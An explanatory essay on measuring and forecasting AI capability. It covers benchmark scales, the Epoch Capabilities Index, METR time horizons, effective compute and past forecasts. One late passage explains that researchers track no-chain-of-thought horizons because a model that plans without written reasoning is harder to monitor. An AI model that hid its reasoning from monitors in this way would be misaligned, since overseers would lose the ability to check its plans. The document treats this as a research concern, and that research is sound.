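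The first score covers the original 50 problems, and the second covers a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors lower the highest score a model can reach. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns about 25%. A model that rises from 25% to 50% on such a test has gone from knowing none of the answers to knowing a third of them, even though its score has only doubled.

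### Three speeds from the same scores

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve between the floor and the ceiling, so the same improvement in a model adds many points in the middle and few near the ends. Analysts can straighten the curve by converting a score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Scores of 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are about one unit apart on this scale.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, shows how much the choice of scale matters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best score at 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026, 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra). The table gives the approximate pace in each period.

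| Period in 2026 | Percentage points a month | Doublings a month | Log-odds units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July | 7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| July to September | 24 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Depending on the column, the rate of progress more than tripled, halved or stayed the same. Three scores are too few to establish a trend on any of these scales. The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI designed. The 62.7% score is the fairer comparison with earlier models.

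*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that the mix of questions matters too. It describes FrontierMath as 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. The ranking can also be unclear, because one model might solve 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the Tier 4 problems while another solves 60% and 5%. The essay reports roughly this pattern for two of Google's Gemini 3 models. It concludes that such scores can loosely rank models and record milestones, but that the shape of the curve over time means little.

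### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by letting harder benchmarks take over from easier ones. It uses the statistical model behind the sixfold estimate of efficiency gains described earlier. Ho and colleagues assume that model m scores on benchmark b

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope sets how wide a range of models the benchmark can compare. With a slope of 1, scores go from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of capability, and with a slope of 4 they do so over 1.1 units.

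Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. An intermediate model scores 95%, so its capability is about 3. The intermediate model scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be about 5. A new model tested only on the hard benchmark scores 73%, so its capability is about 6.

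In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale for capability, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19% higher on the second, and Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless.

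Two models define the scale, so their scores have no error margin, and Epoch AI gives every other model's uncertainty relative to them. New test results can shift old scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.75, while a later Epoch AI table lists it at 147.51, a difference of about a month of progress at the current rate.

A single number summarizes a model's benchmark performance fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a formula that uses one number per model explained 81% of the variation on average. But the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a programming test and overestimated several Claude models' scores on a test that involves images. The ranking of the leading models of September 2026 also depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI scores GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software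 engineering alone Fable leads by 167 to 164.

*Messier* (2026) partly checks the ECI, using results on individual tasks instead of average scores. It fitted a simpler model, in which every task has the same slope, and its ranking of 74 AI models was similar to the ECI's (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so this result supports the ECI's ranking but not the distances between its scores.

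### A faster straight line

Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The table shows some of the record-setting models in each group.

| Model | Released | Reasoning | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
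| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | no | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | yes | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | yes | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Progress was uneven around the average of 6 points a year. The best models without reasoning gained almost nothing between March 2023 and February 2024, then gained 11 points in the following year, which is close to the pace of reasoning models. The early scores are uncertain enough that the flat year may not be real. If it was, progress sped up before the first reasoning model came out.

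Earlier analyses dated the change to April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reported gains of about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the factor of two they had set for declaring an acceleration. However, their method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

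Epoch AI ran a more thorough test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. These ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well.

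The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so they may all reflect the same gain in that kind of work.

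A change of slope and exponential growth lead to different forecasts. After a change of slope, the frontier gains a larger but constant number of points each year. If the index were growing exponentially from a fixed baseline, each year's gain would be larger than the last by a constant factor. The frontier rose about 13 points from September 2024 to September 2025, from 136.6 to 150, and 16 points the next year. If the yearly gain had multiplied again by 14/6, as it did when reasoning models arrived, the second gain would have been about 31 points. The increase from 13 to 16 is within the uncertainty of the scores, so the data so far look more like one change of slope.

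### The same progress as a line and as an exponential

A straight line on the ECI doesn't rule out exponential growth in something else. In the formula above, a model's odds of success on a benchmark, p/(1 − p), are

odds = e^(α(C − D))

When the capability score C rises at a steady rate, the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially. Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55 units a year at the frontier (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the odds double every 15 months on a benchmark with a slope of 1, such as WinoGrande, and every 7.5 months on one with a slope of 2. The doubling time therefore depends on the benchmark's slope, and the formula gives no doubling time for capability itself.

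The time horizon is another quantity that grows exponentially while the ECI rises in a line. Ho and colleagues related the two with the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each doubling of the horizon takes 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the published index. Epoch AI gives a rounder figure of 5 points.

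The scores and METR's published horizons allow a direct comparison.

| Step | Time | ECI points | Doublings of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 23.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 5.0 | 1.75 | 2.8 |

The fall from 4.0 to 2.8 points per doubling could mean that horizons have started to grow faster relative to benchmark scores, but the evidence is weak. Only Opus 4.6's horizon includes METR's March 2026 correction, and lowering GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% would widen the gap, with figures of 4.2 and 2.4. The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon matters far more, because its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours allows anything from 8.7 points per doubling down to 1.2.

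At 4 to 5 points per doubling, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling every 3.4 to 4.3 months. METR's estimates are 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024. The two measures therefore give roughly the same pace of progress, even though one rises linearly and the other exponentially.

Measured in ECI points, capability rose steadily from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.6, with the last six months accounting for 17% of the total rise. When capability is measured in minutes, the same six months account for 71%.

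"Capability doubled" therefore has no meaning until the speaker names a unit. The two most plausible are task length and economic value.

### Task length as the unit

Task length is the best candidate from within AI testing, because minutes have a true zero, no ceiling and an everyday meaning. Nguyen and Fithian call this approach "capability anchoring", or expressing an abstract ability in a unit from outside the test. Reading researchers did something similar with the Lexile scale. The link between horizons and the ECI also suggests task length captures more than skill at METR's particular tasks. Ho and colleagues predicted horizons better from their combined score than from most single benchmarks. The median single benchmark explained 62% of the variation in horizons.

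Nguyen and Fithian say anchoring works only if the outside unit predicts which tasks are hard for AI and equal steps in that unit mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The time humans take to complete a task meets the first condition for METR's software tasks, but not for questions about videos. It doesn't meet the second condition between 2 and 30 minutes.

A deeper objection is that time horizons measure the length of tasks, and a task twice as long need not take twice the ability. A clerk who can copy addresses for eight hours is not eight times as capable as one who stops after an hour, while an eight-hour proof may be beyond someone who can do any number of one-hour proofs. The ratio between two horizons is a ratio of working times, and treating it as a ratio of ability requires a further assumption.

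### Economic value as the unit

Measuring capability in dollars avoids some of these problems. Dollars also form a ratio scale, and they cover every field in which people pay for work. Buyers decide how much a gain in programming matters compared with a gain in translation, so no test designer has to choose the weights. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* includes AI agents' profits and studies of how much faster people work with AI among the measures with natural units. It describes economic data as slower to arrive and harder to collect than test scores, but generally more meaningful.

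How much buyers pay depends on much more than a model's capability. If two companies sell equally good models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, even though the work is worth as much to the buyer as before. Zhu estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 40% a year, so prices can change while capability stays the same. Revenue can also rise while models stay the same, because companies take time to reorganise their work around a new tool. Google's revenue from products built on its generative models grew nearly ninefold in the year to early 2026, but this doesn't show that the models became nine times as capable.

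Value per task has fewer of these distortions. A researcher could give successive models a fixed set of paid jobs and add up what clients would have paid for the acceptable results. But the set has a maximum total value, so its score would saturate like any other benchmark's. Adding harder or better-paid jobs would remove that limit, but the growth rate would then depend partly on which jobs the researcher added.

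## Combining the trends into a forecast of capability

Many forecasters start from the inputs, which lets them avoid choosing a unit for capability. They multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, extend the product a few years ahead, and judge what the resulting models could do. Researchers call this product effective compute. If a new model uses ten times as much training compute as an old one and its methods are five times as efficient, it has 50 times the effective compute.

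The best-known forecast of this kind is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He called his method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases).

### Adding up effective compute

Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of √10, or 3.2. Multiplying the two factors is the same as adding their logarithms:

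0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude a year

Effective compute would then grow tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, and 10,000-fold over four years. His forecast for the end of 2027 was higher, at roughly 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, with a range from 1,000 to 1 million. It was higher partly because the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release, and partly because he thought compute alone might grow almost 1,000-fold by then, faster than his trend.

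Current estimates give a slightly larger sum. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls 2.7-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. The table also shows the result with the sixfold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues derived from benchmark scores.

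| Source of the efficiency rate | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's trend | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10,000-fold |
| Loss of language models | 13.5-fold (8 to 33) | 3.2 months | 33,000-fold (4,700 to 1.1 million) |
| Benchmark scores | 30-fold (5 to 250) | 2.4 months | 810,000-fold (625 to 3.9 billion) |

The range in the second row is a 95% interval that assumes the errors in the two rates are independent. The range in the third row includes only the error in efficiency, which is so large that the error in compute hardly matters. After four years, the top of the third row's range is six million times the bottom.

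The sum leaves out a third kind of progress, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". It covers changes that let a trained model make better use of abilities it already has, such as reasoning in steps, using tools and checking its own work. He thought these gains were roughly as large as the other two but could not put them on the same scale. On METR's agent tasks, for example, GPT-4 scored 5% as a base model, 20% as released, and nearly 40% after later improvements to its training and surrounding software. OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months of the essay, and the ECI has since risen more than twice as fast as it did for models without reasoning. Even an exact forecast of effective compute would have missed this change.

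### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying compute by efficiency works only if the two are independent. Many improved methods save more compute in larger models, so some of the measured gain in efficiency comes from growth in compute. The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on which older method researchers compare against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that progress can look unlimited against one reference model and nonexistent against another.

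This matters most when a forecaster extends the two trends separately. If compute stopped growing, better methods would still raise effective compute 100-fold in four years on Aschenbrenner's trend. The rise would be only 1.4-fold if just the gains that don't depend on scale continued, at 9% a year. His sum can therefore badly overestimate progress after a slowdown, even if it describes the past correctly.

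Analysts can also count work on running chips efficiently twice. If better software raises a training run from 30% to 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the run performs a third more FLOP in the same time. A count of FLOP already includes that gain, so an analyst who also records it as an efficiency gain multiplies by 1.33 twice. Analysts may instead undercount this work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that engineers must keep improving their software just to hold this percentage steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. Outsiders then see only growth in compute, although much of it depended on new software.

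The sixfold estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it already includes reasoning and other improvements made after the first stage of training. Adding unhobbling to it would count those improvements twice. Aschenbrenner avoided this by using efficiency rates for base models, but replacing those rates in his sum with the newer one would introduce the double counting.

### Why doubled inputs do not double capability

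More effective compute lowers a model's loss, but slowly. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as a small power of training compute:

L = a · C^(−0.05)

Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Each added unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from one unit to two lowers it by 3.4%, but going from ten to eleven lowers it by only 0.5%. To reduce the loss by the same percentage every year, developers have to multiply their compute by the same factor every year. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, the loss falls by about 12% a year.

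Aschenbrenner's reply is that small falls in loss can bring large gains on tasks. He cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems followed a predictable curve over a millionfold range of compute, once OpenAI plotted the average logarithm of the success rate. A simple case shows why that works. If a task has one correct answer of n tokens and L is the model's average loss on those tokens, the chance of producing the whole answer is

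p = e^(−nL)

The logarithm of the success rate p is proportional to the loss, so it improves along the same smooth curve. With 10,000 times the effective compute, the loss falls to 63% of its earlier value. This raises the success rate 13-fold on the hardest task, from 0.1% to 1.3%, but by a smaller factor on easier ones, from 5% to 15% and from 90% to 94%.

Real tasks usually have many acceptable answers, and part of the loss never goes away, so these numbers are only illustrative. The reply is a good answer to the claim that a 3.4% fall in loss must be trivial, but it helps less with forecasting because the curve is different for every task. Aschenbrenner writes that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph", but a forecaster has to find that graph before the results come in.

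The time horizon responds to compute far more strongly than loss does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family differ in compute but share training methods. The paper estimates that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454, so doubling compute multiplies the horizon by 1.37. Ho and colleagues linked compute to benchmark scores and scores to horizons. Their formulas imply a power of about 0.62, so doubling compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.54.

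By these estimates, the horizon doubles with every 1.6 to 2.2 doublings of effective compute. Effective compute doubles every 3.2 months, so the horizon should double every five to seven months. METR's series since 2019 fits that range, with a doubling time of about six and a half months, but its series since 2023 has a shorter doubling time of 4.3 months. Unhobbling may account for the difference.

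### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

The same relationships can be used to divide past progress between compute and better methods. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods add 0.30, slightly more than half of the total. That total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year that they measured at the frontier.

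For the time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues start from the equation

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

where g_Y, g_C and g_A are the continuous growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and γ is the power of 0.454. They know every term except g_A. Solving for it gives 1.27, which means that efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute grew 4.4-fold a year, one of Epoch AI's estimates for recent models, algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons. The interval for efficiency allows anything from 31% to 71%.

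*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) covers a different kind of progress, the time people save by using AI for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56% of the saving to compute and 44% to algorithms. The 44% is whatever compute doesn't explain, so it also includes users getting better at working with AI.

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute, so the nearly half of progress attributed to algorithms might not continue if compute stopped growing. These shares of past growth don't show how much of the algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

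### Forecasts for a slowdown in compute

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this dependence. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments, with a constant r that reflects how hard new ideas are to find. If compute for experiments and for training both grow at the rate g, the equation becomes

g_Y = γ(1 + r)g

All growth in the horizon now comes from compute, either directly or through better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

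They applied this rule to OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. A model would then reach a 50% horizon of one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth in compute slows.

The table applies the same rule to METR's 131-day doubling time and the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It assumes that the compute growth in the first column begins immediately and covers experiments as well as training. A working month is counted as 167 hours.

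| Growth in compute | Yearly growth | Horizon doubles every | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend in training compute | 5-fold | 131 days | mid-2027 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 165 days | late 2027 |
| Same pace as newly sold chips | 2.5-fold | 230 days | mid-2028 |
| Flat spending on better chips | 1.49-fold | 529 days | mid-2031 |

OpenAI's construction plans suggest only a mild slowdown at first. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI calculates that capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which is one reading of OpenAI's internal forecast.

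Whitfill and colleagues' evidence for the rule is limited, because it comes from two families of models and they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The points fit a straight line on logarithmic axes well, but the line flattens slightly among the largest models. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would cause a longer delay, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

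The recent acceleration is a bigger problem for the rule. Since 2024, METR's horizons have doubled more than twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. Growth in training compute has not sped up to match, so something else must have contributed, most likely the new training for reasoning. If that was a one-off gain, horizons may return to their old relationship with compute from a higher starting point. Even then, 2033 looks late for month-long tasks, which are fewer than four doublings away from the 12-hour horizon.

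Whitfill and colleagues also rule out the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to make up for scarce compute. In a model by Tadepalli, AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and efficiency gains let the same chips do more of that work. With fixed compute and a fixed number of researchers, progress in the model keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough and its output per chip grows fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Output per chip was the more limiting condition in 80% of them, and uncertainty about efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

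In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute for experiments limits research, and AI researchers would need it as much as human ones do. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out this constraint. His 49% figure is too high if experiments are the main bottleneck, but the delays that Whitfill and colleagues predict are too long if good ideas and careful engineering can replace many experiments.

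### Three years from a 12-hour horizon

A simpler forecast extends the time horizon directly, without using the inputs. The table starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and continues for three years, to February 2029. It uses three doubling times. The longest, 6.8 months, is O'Neill and colleagues' estimate for METR's whole series. The other two are METR's own estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024.

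| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon in February 2029 | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5.3 | 470 hours | about 3 months |
| 131 days | 8.4 | 3,900 hours | about 2 years |
| 89 days | 12.3 | 60,000 hours | about 30 years |

The highest forecast is almost 130 times the lowest, though all three rates come from METR's data. The starting value matters less than the growth rate. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, those endpoints lead to forecasts of 1,700 and 22,000 hours, a 12-fold difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper on time horizons, makes the same point about long forecasts.

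These forecasts are 50% horizons. If METR's success curve has a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, so the middle forecast falls from 3,900 hours to about 1,000. With a slope of 0.66, the value calculated earlier from OpenAI's research tasks for October 2026, it falls to about 480 hours. The 60,000-hour forecast is hard to interpret at any success rate because no one person works on a single task for 30 years. METR could not time people on such a task, and in practice a team would do a project of that size.

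### The expected error of an extended trend

The spread between three plausible rates is not a proper error margin. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of past changes in the data and τ the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

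K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the growth rate, which the forecaster estimates from only m changes. That estimate has variance K²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies any error in the rate by τ. For short series and long forecasts, the second term dominates.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They went back to past dates, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from six years of data and compared nearly 6,400 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so shocks partly repeat. With a parameter θ for this repetition, the variance becomes

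K² · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well.

The formula can also give a rough error margin for METR's horizons. The best models released by the end of February, May, August and November 2025 and February 2026 had horizons of about 1, 2, 3.6, 5.3 and 12 hours. These five values give four quarterly changes, so m is 4. The average change in the natural logarithm is 0.62 and K is 0.17. Three years ahead is 12 quarters:

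τ + τ²/m = 12 + 144/4 = 48

Three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. The horizon grew 12-fold in that year, so three more such years would bring it to 12 × 12³, or about 20,700 hours. K is estimated from four changes, so the interval uses Student's t-distribution to allow for error in that estimate. The 95% interval runs from 450 to 960,000 hours without repeated shocks, and from about 150 hours to 2.9 million hours with θ = 0.63.

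The same method forecasts a horizon of 144 hours for February 2027, one year ahead, with an interval from 20 to 1,000 hours. That range is still wide, but it excludes a horizon as short as the 12 hours already reached.

These intervals are rough. Farmer and Lafond fitted θ to yearly costs, not quarterly task lengths, and their approximation is poor when m is small. The intervals may well be too narrow, because faster technologies in their data also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its typical yearly shock was about as large as its average yearly improvement. In the METR series, the typical shock is only about a seventh as large as the average improvement, which may be luck over a single year.

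Measurement error also makes the forecast uncertain. This method estimates the growth rate from only the first and last values, so an error in Opus 4.6's horizon affects both the starting point and the rate. The central forecast for February 2029 is 20,700 hours, but it would fall to 790 hours if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours and rise to 19 million if it was 66.

### How earlier capability forecasts turned out

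Most capability forecasts that can already be checked underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how models would score the following June on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best models solved about 5% of the problems when the test came out that year. By mid-2022 they solved 50%, far above the top of the forecasters' range, as Aschenbrenner recounts. The researchers who built the test had expected progress to require new algorithmic ideas, not just larger models.

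METR's own early projection has also been too slow so far. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and assumed it would double every 218 days. Reaching month-long tasks takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, which gives a date of about September 2029. On that schedule, the horizon in February 2026 would have been two and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is more than twice the projected value. The date for month-long tasks can't be checked yet, but at any of the three doubling times in the earlier table, models would reach them by the spring of 2028. METR had presented its projection as a naive extrapolation and expected AI's help with research to speed up the later doublings.

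Forecasters who knew about the acceleration still underestimated it. Cotra, a METR researcher, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By February, she considered her software engineering predictions "much too conservative".

A forecast about models that answer without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) seems to have failed even faster. Researchers care about this ability because a model that can plan without writing anything down is harder to monitor. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, used data up to April of that year. Its median forecast was that time horizons without CoT could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. If that is right, the model passed 7 minutes more than a year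 earlier than forecast.

However, the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the tests contained too few tasks that it failed. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The estimate is about an hour with one imaginary benchmark and about 15 minutes with 20.

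The post also reports a much lower figure for Astra, a median of two to three minutes across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable individual horizons. This is about the same as the 3 minutes that *Think Fast* gives for the earlier GPT-5.5, but the comparison understates Astra's progress because it leaves out the tests Astra had nearly mastered. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It clearly improved a great deal, but the evidence that it passed 7 minutes is weaker than the headline range suggests.

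Forecasts that were too fast have mostly gone wrong by extending the growth of inputs or by applying test results to real work. Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months soon after OpenAI published that trend, and a forecaster who had used that rate in a sum like Aschenbrenner's would have expected effective compute to grow more than 30-fold a year. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal work and found that the horizons were also far too long. Farmer and Lafond found a similar tendency in older technologies, whose costs fell somewhat less than the trend predicted when the forecast reached more than 11 years ahead. They also cite one case in which expert judgment did no better, with forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

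Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but parts of it can already be checked. He put GPT-4's training compute between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used 12 to 60 times as much in July 2025, and growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have given about 15 times. He also predicted that a leading company would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in one minute in 2027. At a third of its top speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could repeat GPT-4's training computation in 2 to 11 hours. If efficiency has kept improving 2.7-fold a year since GPT-4, matching its performance would take 4 to 18 minutes, ignoring the difficulty of dividing such a short run among so many chips. The inputs are therefore close to his schedule, but this is little evidence for his main claim, that AI will do a researcher's job by the end of 2027.

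Predictions about human-level AI are even harder to grade, because none of the predicted dates has arrived and nobody can yet tell whether they are too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers only a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The researchers in that large survey put the full automation of labour in 2116. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.
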